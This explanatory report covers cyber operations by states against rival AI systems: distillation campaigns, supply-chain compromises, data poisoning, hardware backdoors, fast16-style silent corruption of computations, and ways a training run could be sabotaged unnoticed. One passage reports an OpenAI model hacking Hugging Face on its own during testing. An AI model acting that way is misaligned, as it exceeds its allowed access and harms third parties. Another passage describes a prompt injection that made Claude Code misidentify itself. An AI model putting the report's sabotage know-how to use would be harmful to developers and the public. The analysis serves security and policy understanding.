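# Cyber operations by rival states against each other's AI systems and data centres

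## What is there to attack in a rival's AI system?

Cyber operations against artificial intelligence (AI) are intrusions by one state into the computers, software and machinery that another state or its companies use to build and run AI. Some are meant to copy the rival's work, and others to damage it deliberately, which is sabotage. Sabotage can take the form of corruption, which leaves a system running but makes its results wrong or worse, or disruption, which visibly slows or stops it. There is little public evidence of states sabotaging AI, so analysts rely heavily on attacks against other targets, such as power grids and a uranium enrichment plant, and on laboratory experiments and argument.

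Governments take an interest in AI systems because armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary businesses now use them. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, adds that AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps with little human direction) are taking over complicated work, and that an outage in the data centres that run them could interrupt vital national functions.

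In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026), of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, treat AI as an instrument of national power comparable to an air force. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects in which chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers feed a country's computing capability, which in turn feeds its national power. A government can act on each input to raise its own capability, and a rival can act on the same input to lower it. The model is qualitative, so it can show where a rival might attack but not how much an attack would achieve. Clancy and Naugle left poisoned training data and tampered chips for later work, so the diagram covers disruption much better than corruption.

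### The parts of the system

AI models depend on accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres house these chips in racks of servers, and the largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of them. An attacker could tamper with a chip, a cable or a cooling unit before it reaches the data centre to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists such tampering among the techniques that defenders neglect and describes parts made in China as especially risky. These assessments are expert judgement, informed by 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security.

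Clancy and Naugle cite figures of 30 to 100 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers, rising to 250. Above about 100 kilowatts, a rack needs liquid cooling. Separate computers, known as operational technology, run the pumps, chillers and power supplies. An attacker who controlled these computers could stop the chips without touching any AI software.

Developers also need training data, the text, images and code a model learns from. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) notes that developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it. An outsider could poison the data by adding material that teaches the model something its developers did not intend. Data poisoning may not require breaking into any computer system.

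The next target is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Clancy and Naugle found a median training time of 1,572 hours, about 65 days, among 13 notable models of 2025 with a known training time. An attacker inside the system could halt the run, or could try to introduce errors too small to notice, much as the Stuxnet malware wrecked Iranian centrifuges without their operators' knowledge.

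The training run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Engineers save copies of the weights partway through, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from them after a failure. An attacker could copy, alter or delete these files. RAND regards the weights as the critical thing to protect from thieves, because they condense all the data, computing and algorithmic improvement that went into them. A rival who has the weights doesn't have to assemble all of that again, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it.

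Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the owner may never learn of the theft. An intruder could also alter the weights without stealing anything, as SecurityWeek, a trade news site, noted in 2024. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and IAPS points out that this makes them impossible to memorise and harder to smuggle out unseen. Algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better, lack the protection of size. A later RAND study found them harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across an organisation.

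The last stage is inference, running the trained model to answer requests or do work. Commercial models have to be reachable online for this, which limits how far their owners can isolate them. An attacker could flood the service with bogus requests, take down the machines behind it, or swap in altered weights to change its answers. Clancy and Naugle cite figures that put training's recent share of AI data-centre capacity at nearly 70 per cent, and they expect the balance to shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. If they are right, a growing share of what a rival could disrupt will be AI that is already in use.

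### A few large, known places

Much of this activity takes place in a small number of very large buildings. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Project Rainier as the biggest site in November 2026. Amazon runs it for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.

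These sites grow so fast that published figures go out of date within months. Clancy and Naugle's June 2026 paper reprints earlier Epoch AI estimates of 751 megawatts for Rainier and 295 for Abilene. For Rainier, they assumed 0.61 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, or about 458,000 litres an hour at full load. They also added 14 per cent to the power estimate for cooling and other overheads, for a total demand of about 856 megawatts. They estimated the floor space at roughly 54,000 square metres, assuming for simplicity that the building holds standard racks of one older Nvidia chip.

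All these numbers are approximate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five, so New Carlisle's actual capacity might be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The trend is more certain than any single figure. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

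Epoch AI finds and measures the sites with satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes drone photographs. A foreign intelligence service can presumably do at least as well. Clancy and Naugle argue that states already treat such sites as targets, and cite Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. But one site may run many jobs for several customers, and Epoch AI's list misses smaller data centres that together use a significant amount of power, so disabling one building would not necessarily stop a model.

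### One break-in, four aims

An intruder may want to steal, corrupt, disrupt or preposition. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access in peacetime in order to attack later. The National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014), a primer from the US National Academies, compares the first three to a burglary of a filing cabinet. After picking the lock, the burglar can copy the papers (theft), replace some pages with forgeries (corruption) or pour ink over them all (disruption).

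Breaking into a computer system requires a way to reach it and a weakness to exploit. An intruder may reach it over the internet, or by tricking, bribing or blackmailing someone who works for its operator. In a supply-chain compromise, the intruder gets in through software, hardware or services that the target buys or downloads from others. For example, a supplier's employee who is loyal to a foreign state might add malicious code at the factory. The most valuable weakness is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Intruders hoard zero-days because a victim who discovers a break-in will usually repair the flaw that allowed it.

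Owners of sensitive systems often protect them with an air gap, which means keeping the network physically unconnected to the internet. The National Research Council notes that a computer sealed in a metal box, with no way for information to pass in or out, is entirely secure but useless. Any working system has to take in data and programs. RAND lists 38 routes by which a thief might get at model weights, including unpatched software, extortion, armed break-in and digital access to air-gapped networks. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. Many of the same routes would serve a saboteur, but RAND studied only theft, not how feasible sabotage would be.

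Once inside, the intruder may leave an implant, which is malicious code that stays in the system. An implant can lie idle until a set date, an outside instruction or some event in the machine. Its controller may also be able to update it remotely, so the purpose of a break-in can change long afterwards. *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* (Brown, 2015) gives the example of malware that lets its controller log in as an administrator, who can read, copy or delete everything on the network. In an AI company, the same account might be used to steal model checkpoints or to sabotage them.

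Spying also helps a state prepare sabotage. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that a state building a precise cyber weapon usually has to enter the target's network well in advance, study it and tailor the code to what it finds. The state cannot build the weapon at home and deploy it when war comes, as it would a missile. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, applied the point to AI, saying that stolen algorithmic secrets can speed up a rival's research and also expose the victim to better-informed sabotage.

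### What the victim can tell

Spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods, so the victim sees much the same thing in either case, but the difference matters in law. Brown writes that espionage is neither lawful nor unlawful under international law and that states mostly put up with it, whereas the UN Charter prohibits the use of force. Brown places prepositioning in a category between the two and likens it to planting explosives for later use.

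US agencies had to make this judgement about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they link to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published an advisory called *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, describing intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Some had lasted at least five years. The intruders took login credentials and, by industry accounts, little else, and they returned to refresh the credentials when they went stale. In some cases they could reach operational technology, which might have let them interfere with the cooling of server rooms. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was prepositioning for disruption, a strong inference from its choice of targets and this pattern of behaviour.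 The Washington Times (2026) reported that CISA repeated the warning that year.

The same reasoning would work less well at an AI company. A water utility holds few secrets, so a foreign state that stays hidden in its network for years probably wants something other than information. An AI company has both secrets worth stealing and a training run worth sabotaging, so investigators can infer little about an intruder's aim from the choice of target. The National Research Council observes that examining the malware can settle the question. But Volt Typhoon mainly used administrative tools already on its victims' machines, which left investigators little malware to examine.

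Buchanan adds that some intrusions are defensive. A government may enter a rival's network to find out what attacks the rival is planning, which takes at least as much access as a crude data-wiping attack. Policymakers who find the intruder have to guess its purpose, and Buchanan expects their guess to depend on how much they trust the other state and how critical the network is. If they think an attack is imminent, they may escalate or strike first, even where neither side meant any harm.

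Working out who carried out an attack is a separate task, called attribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of past attacks written for the US Congress, describes it as difficult but not impossible. Investigators study the intruder's techniques and malware, look for the servers that controlled the operation, and combine this evidence with what governments and companies know about likely motives. They can start only once somebody notices something is wrong. It is obvious when a data centre goes offline, but engineers may blame a slightly disappointing model on a bug or bad luck, in which case no investigation begins.

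## What have states done to each other's AI systems so far?

Most known operations against AI companies have been attempts to copy their work. The public record also includes break-ins that a saboteur could have exploited, attacks on one company's online service and covert publicity campaigns against data centres. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had corrupted a rival's training run.

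The quality of the evidence varies. Sometimes investigators publish the technical traces that led them to a culprit, so other specialists can check their work. More often, a government or company makes an accusation and keeps most of its evidence private. For a few incidents, the only source is a press report. Many of the alleged culprits are companies or criminal groups, so it is often unclear whether a state was involved.

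### Copying a model by questioning it

The largest set of accusations concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To do it with a competitor's model, a developer needs only an account, since the competitor sells access. The weights never leave the competitor's computers, and the result is a different model with some of the original's abilities.

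On 8 September 2026, the NSA (National Security Agency, the main US agency for electronic spying), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a vast scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024 from the leading American models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

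US developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through intermediaries. Some requests went through cloud providers, or through resellers that strip out information about the customer. Others used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Developers usually hide that reasoning because it is especially useful for training.

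The agencies described in unusual detail which company copied what. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Outsiders can't check most of this because the US developers hold the account records. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek first published R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the period they gave still ends before either US model was released.

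The US developers had already made similar accusations. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, summarises what they disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions. These companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, but they also hold the usage logs needed to detect such copying.

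The Chinese state's role in these campaigns is much less clear. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web pointed out, being aware of a campaign is different from directing it. Google also reported attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning in February and, according to Fox News, attributed them to "private-sector companies". On the published evidence, the distillation campaigns are commercial copying that Beijing probably knew about and did not stop.

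The advisory also contains one allegation of tampering. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development, and the agencies say it tried to trick the agent into identifying as a MiniMax product. It allegedly did this through prompt injection, which means inserting text into a model's input to override its instructions. The agencies gave no motive, but one guess is that MiniMax wanted to keep Claude's name out of the material it was collecting. Calling this sabotage would be a stretch, because prompt injection affects only the session in which it happens and does not change the model's weights, so other customers would have noticed nothing.

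China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the American allegations that go beyond ordinary distillation, which concern fraudulent accounts and proxies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the specific reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, according to Global Times in *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, which covered the advisory in *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned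 AI Models* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying helped. Just Security notes that the gain is hard to measure and probably depends on the skill being copied and on how well the copier can use the data. The US agencies believe the gain was large. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

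### Spoiling the copies

The agencies also advised US developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied material would be worth less. The agencies present this as self-defence, and the rival would have taken the data without permission, but a developer who followed the advice would still be deliberately corrupting a rival's training data, if only mildly. This may be the closest the public record comes to an official recommendation to spoil a foreign competitor's training.

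The Next Web objected that developers would be acting on suspicion. An ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Other defences carry less of this risk. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, as the China technology commentator Zhou Zhou described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

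Washington can also slow Chinese developers openly, by restricting their access to chips. Distillation weakens that policy because it lets a developer build on a rival's abilities instead of recreating them, as Reuters noted in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The restrictions may still have a large effect. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot is right, a trade rule could set it back by at least six months, so a covert attack would have to achieve a good deal to be worth the extra risk.

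### Insiders and break-ins

The best-proven theft was committed by an insider. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A San Francisco jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. The stolen documents described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, and would help a competitor build a similar system or a saboteur understand Google's. The case is evidence of theft for China's benefit, but the public record doesn't show that a Chinese intelligence service recruited the engineer.

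The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told staff about the break-in but not the public or the FBI.

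In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, on its own while OpenAI was testing it, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026). Investigators who find an intruder in an AI company's network now also have to rule out an autonomous AI model before they blame a foreign state. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a different kind of case, in which Chinese state hackers used Claude to attack other organisations.

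### Access that a saboteur could use

In 2026, hackers linked to North Korea got malicious code to run inside OpenAI's software-building process by compromising Axios, a free software library that programmers use to let their applications communicate over the web. Its most popular version has over 100 million downloads a week.

Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, reconstructed the attack in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. The attacker took over the account of one of the library's maintainers and, for about three hours on 31 March, used it to add a malicious component to two Axios releases. Any computer that installed either release also ran the component, which identified the operating system, downloaded a matching implant and tried to erase its traces. The implant contacted its controller every 60 seconds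 and could list files or run any program the controller sent.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group that mainly seeks money. Their evidence is public. The implant is an upgraded version of one the group had used before, with the same unusual identifying text and hiding places on disk. The attacker's server had also received connections from a network address previously used by UNC1069. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that Microsoft, which calls the group Sapphire Sleet, came to the same conclusion. This is the strongest attribution of any incident in this section, though it doesn't establish how closely the North Korean government directs the group.

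OpenAI reported in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process that signs its Mac applications had downloaded and run one of the malicious releases. The process had access to the certificate that shows customers an application comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the timing of events that the attacker probably didn't get the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software or reached user data. The process was vulnerable because it didn't specify an exact version of one of its components and didn't wait before using new releases.

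Six weeks later, malware from another free library infected two OpenAI employees' computers, as the company reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). This time the attacker stole a limited number of login credentials from internal code repositories, which also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. The company had begun to introduce stronger protections after the Axios incident, but these two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI named no attacker, so there is no basis for counting this as a state operation.

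Criminals use the same route. Larsen and colleagues mention TeamPCP, a group that poisoned several packages to steal passwords and extort money. One was LiteLLM, a library that lets programmers connect their software to many AI models. Neither TeamPCP nor UNC1069 seems to have been interested in AI itself. A group that poisons a library with 100 million weekly downloads will reach AI companies along with its other users. Still, a state that wanted to sabotage OpenAI could have used the same opening and sent different instructions. It would then have had to get from the application-signing process to the computers that train models, and OpenAI did not suggest in either of its notices that anyone did.

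China has also accused a rival of long-term access, though the target was not an AI system. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which produces the standard time that China's power grids, banks and communications networks depend on. The ministry says the operation began in 2022, when the NSA compromised employees' mobile phones, and that the NSA later used 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal network. The ministry described its evidence as irrefutable but included none in the announcement, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the claim.

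The accusation against the NSA resembles the US accusation about the hacking group Volt Typhoon. In both cases, a government claims that its rival gained access to infrastructure that the whole country, including its AI data centres, relies on. The US agencies published much more of their reasoning, and the accusation against the NSA remains one side's allegation.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the clearest example of an AI company whose service came under attack at a moment of international rivalry. On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing R1, the company limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, though existing users could still log in. Its app had just become the most popular free download in Apple's US store, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the attacks and how much from the surge in new users.

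XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QAX, reported that attackers had been flooding DeepSeek with bogus traffic since early January. At the end of the month, traffic also came from HailBot and RapperBot, two botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, that one person can control together. Chinese state media emphasised that many of the attacking IP addresses were in the United States.

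An IP address reveals where a device is, but the person controlling it may be anywhere. Botnet operators also rent out their networks, so the operator may not be the one who wanted the attack. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running RapperBot as a botnet for hire. A government could have hired it, but so could a competitor, an extortionist or a speculator betting against DeepSeek's success. No published evidence establishes who was behind the attack. It is well established that DeepSeek restricted sign-ups, but there is no sign that the attackers reached its models or interrupted a training run.

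### Campaigns against data centres

A state can also try to stop a rival's data centres from being built. In June 2026, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) The operators of one group posed as ordinary Americans and complained on social media that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips, and posted them on X with links to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI believes these operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

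The second group produced cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy. It was linked to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Some of its prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who the operators worked for.

OpenAI could read the operators' prompts and some of their internal work reports, so it had good evidence of what they were trying to do. Its evidence on who paid for the campaigns is weaker. The company is also an interested party, since it needs new data centres and was a target of the false claims. Even so, it reported that most posts got little or no response and that it found no evidence the campaigns had changed public opinion.

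US Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese attempts to turn the public against data centres, and the chair of a House committee made a similar request to the Trump administration. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports both requests and recommends sanctions on the contractors. FDD cites a precedent from 2022, when covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose plants for processing rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. This precedent makes Chinese interest in such campaigns more believable, but it does not show that foreigners are behind much of the opposition to data centres, which has plenty of domestic causes and supporters in both parties.

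Russian networks have tried something more direct, by publishing articles in the hope that chatbots will absorb them.

### What military texts recommend

Official texts give some idea of what armed forces want to be able to do. The US military's public manual on cyberspace operations, Joint Publication 3-12, covers degrading, disrupting, destroying and manipulating an opponent's systems. These categories match disruption and corruption fairly well, but the manual deals with computer systems in general, and an AI cluster would be one more possible target. American writing specifically about attacks on AI has mostly focused on defence. In 2021, for example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, warned that opponents could poison the data or deceive the models that US forces rely on.

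Chinese military writers have discussed the offensive side more openly. Articles in the military press suggest "counter-AI" operations that would feed an opponent's system misleading data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, and attack the hardware and networks that supply its computing power. The articles mainly concern battlefield AI, such as systems that identify targets, and deal less with the commercial data centres where companies train large models. They are also closer to professional debate than to orders. They make it reasonable to assume that the Chinese military has thought about corrupting AI systems as well as disrupting them, but they don't show whether it has tried either against an American AI company.

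### Why there may be cases nobody knows about

No corruption of a training run has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful saboteur has good reason to keep quiet, because the damage continues only while the victim trusts the results. A victim who discovers the sabotage may also keep quiet, because announcing it would worry customers and investors and reveal to the attacker what the company's engineers can detect.

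The law doesn't always require companies to disclose cyber incidents. Those listed on US stock exchanges must disclose incidents that would matter to investors, but a company that caught a corrupted training run early and restarted it from a checkpoint might decide the incident was too minor to qualify. A 2023 break-in at OpenAI became public more than a year later, and only because people told a newspaper about it.

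Even operations that leave plenty of evidence can take years to become public. The distillation campaigns left millions of requests in the developers' own logs, but the advisory came in September 2026, nearly two years after the alleged copying began. An operation that introduced a few small errors into a months-long computation would leave far less evidence.

The absence of public reports is more informative about disruption. If hackers shut down a major AI service for weeks, millions of customers would notice, even if the company lied about the cause. So it is fairly safe to conclude that no state has yet caused a long outage at a large public AI service by hacking. But an outage at a military or intelligence data centre could stay secret, and so could a corrupted model almost anywhere.

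## How can malware spoil a computation without being noticed?

Malware can corrupt a computation by changing a few numbers inside a program that otherwise runs normally. The best-documented example is fast16, which dates from 2005 and falsified the results of engineering simulations. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first analysis of it in April 2026. SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) reports that a copy had been on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, for nearly a decade, and that only one of those programs flagged it.

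### How fast16 worked

The malware had two main parts, a carrier that copied itself from computer to computer and a driver that altered calculations. The carrier looked for other Windows machines on the same network, got into them through weak or default administrator passwords, and started a copy of itself on each. Before installing itself, it checked for 18 security products and stopped if it found any.

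The driver loaded with the operating system and sat between the disk and the programs. Whenever Windows opened a program, the driver checked whether it came from Intel's compiler, which turns source code into a working program. If so, the driver used 101 rules to search the code for particular sequences of instructions, and rewrote the matching parts in the computer's memory. Most of the changes only diverted the program. One inserted arithmetic that rescaled the program's floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent quantities with fractions.

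SentinelOne ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs they were meant for. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, and all were specialised tools for precise calculation. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA (which simulates crashes and explosions), a Chinese program for structural engineers and a Portuguese program for modelling water.

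In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another. Symantec also worked out that the tampering was aimed at simulations of nuclear weapons. The main routines acted only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only in an implosion weapon, where explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction begins.

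One routine reduced the simulated pressure as density rose, from 100 per cent of its true value at 30 grams per cubic centimetre to 1 per cent at 60. The reduction was linear, so at a density of 33 the program would use about 90 per cent of the true pressure. Another, cruder routine cut certain outputs to a tenth.

These changes are much larger than some accounts suggest. Symantec's reading of the code contradicts *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, in which the Chinese security company Antiy describes alterations beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit that build up over many steps. The tampering was hard to notice mainly because it was selective. A simulated car crash would come out right, and so would the early part of a simulated explosion. The physicist David Albright, quoted in the security newsletter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging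 Nuclear Weapons Tests*, thinks engineers would have accepted readings 1 to 5 per cent too low. In the routine above, the error passes 5 per cent at a density of 31.5, so an expert might have noticed something odd soon afterwards.

Zero Day reports that the false readings would have made a working design look like a failure. Symantec is less sure, because in its own test the simulated uranium was compressed more than it should have been, which might have made a bad design look good. Either error would have wasted the engineers' time.

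An engineer who distrusts a result will often repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne notes that a separate system would have exposed the tampering. But the carrier had probably infected the other computers on the network too. If so, they would all have given the same wrong answer.

There are signs that the engineers suspected something. The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the simulation software. Symantec noticed that the attackers seem to have added support for an old version after a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, prompting the attackers to support it too. If so, the attackers were receiving regular intelligence about what their victims had installed.

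### Who built it, and against whom

The evidence that fast16 came from the US or an ally is good but circumstantial. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, to help them avoid clashing with other hackers. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew of the malware and did not consider it hostile, which would fit an American tool but also an Israeli one. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American (*Fast16 Malware*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

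Iran is the most likely target. Albright told Zero Day that the date, the focus on uranium and the access required all point to Iran, though he couldn't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. SentinelOne also cites a review of Iranian weapons modelling by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which Albright founded, but this is weaker support because the review covers recent studies, not those of 2005. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Albright believes that small-scale computer simulations continued, which would have made them more important to the programme and a better target.

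Nobody has published evidence of an infected computer in Iran, or of how much time the malware's victims lost. Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but considers the timing of its release to be psychological warfare meant to pressure Iran during the current conflict.

### Damage behind normal readings

Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, whereas fast16 falsified the readings without changing anything physical. According to Zero Day, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, and a Dutch mole installed it at the Natanz enrichment plant in the autumn of 2007. Preparations had begun by November 2005. SentinelOne says fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, but Antiy and Zero Day point out that it is counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The two operations were under way at about the same time.

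Stuxnet altered the pressure inside the centrifuges at Natanz and their speed. Its makers chose to damage them gradually, rather than wreck them all at once, so that engineers would struggle to find the cause. It went unnoticed for three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. Its discovery did further harm, because Iranian engineers then had reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch.

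Fortune (2015), citing Reuters, reported that the United States tried malware related to Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme but could not get it onto the right machines because the programme was so secretive and isolated. Fast16 and Stuxnet both depended on access to a closed network and detailed knowledge of one industrial or scientific process. Someone who wanted to corrupt a training run would need the same kind of access and knowledge.

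### Why training forgives some errors

An explosion simulation calculates a result from start to finish, so an error in the middle carries through to the end. Training is more forgiving. The computer shows the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. It then makes a small change and repeats the process with another batch:

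new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a setting that determines the size of each change to the model. The loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, should fall as training goes on, and engineers watch its curve closely.

Each batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient is always somewhat inaccurate. Training works anyway because these inaccuracies point in different directions and largely cancel out. If each step adds a random error of one unit, the total after 10,000 steps is typically about 100 units (the square root of 10,000), but if every error points the same way, the total is 10,000. This sum exaggerates the danger because later gradients counteract earlier errors, but they can't fully correct an error that recurs at every step. The weights then tend to settle where the error cancels the true gradient, rather than where the loss is lowest.

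A tiny systematic error can ruin a training run, and this has happened by accident. Developers often train with low-precision numbers to save time and memory, which means rounding constantly. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a long-standing fault in which training with a popular method called flash attention would suddenly collapse. They traced it to rounding errors that were biased in one direction and reinforced each other from step to step. A small change that removed the bias made training stable again. This failure was conspicuous because the loss exploded, so a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have to find an error large enough to matter but too small to cause a collapse.

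Malware could instead leave the arithmetic alone and change a setting. If it made the learning rate slightly too low, for example, the model would learn more slowly even though every chip calculated correctly. Tests for faulty hardware would find nothing, but anyone who compared the setting with the intended one would see the change immediately. A saboteur could also tamper with the training data, which calls for different methods and defences.

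### What faulty chips do to a model

Even without an attack, a hardware fault can make a chip produce a wrong result without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3. These accidents are the closest natural comparison we have for hidden sabotage.

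In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they silently corrupted data. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The software they used made every healthy machine produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

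Some individual values were wrong by enormous factors, but the error in the whole gradient was at most 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's size. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss curves on all the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily further from those on the healthy machine. One faulty machine calculated correctly for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift about as fast as those on most of the others.

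Different weights are not necessarily worse. The team also fine-tuned a finished model, Mistral 7B, training it further on particular tasks. Most models from faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. The one exception was on a reading-comprehension test called CosmosQA, where the model from the healthy machine scored 90.79 per cent and the model from one faulty machine scored zero. Its loss had jumped too near the end of training for it to recover. Similar jumps occurred earlier in training on two other machines, which still produced good models.

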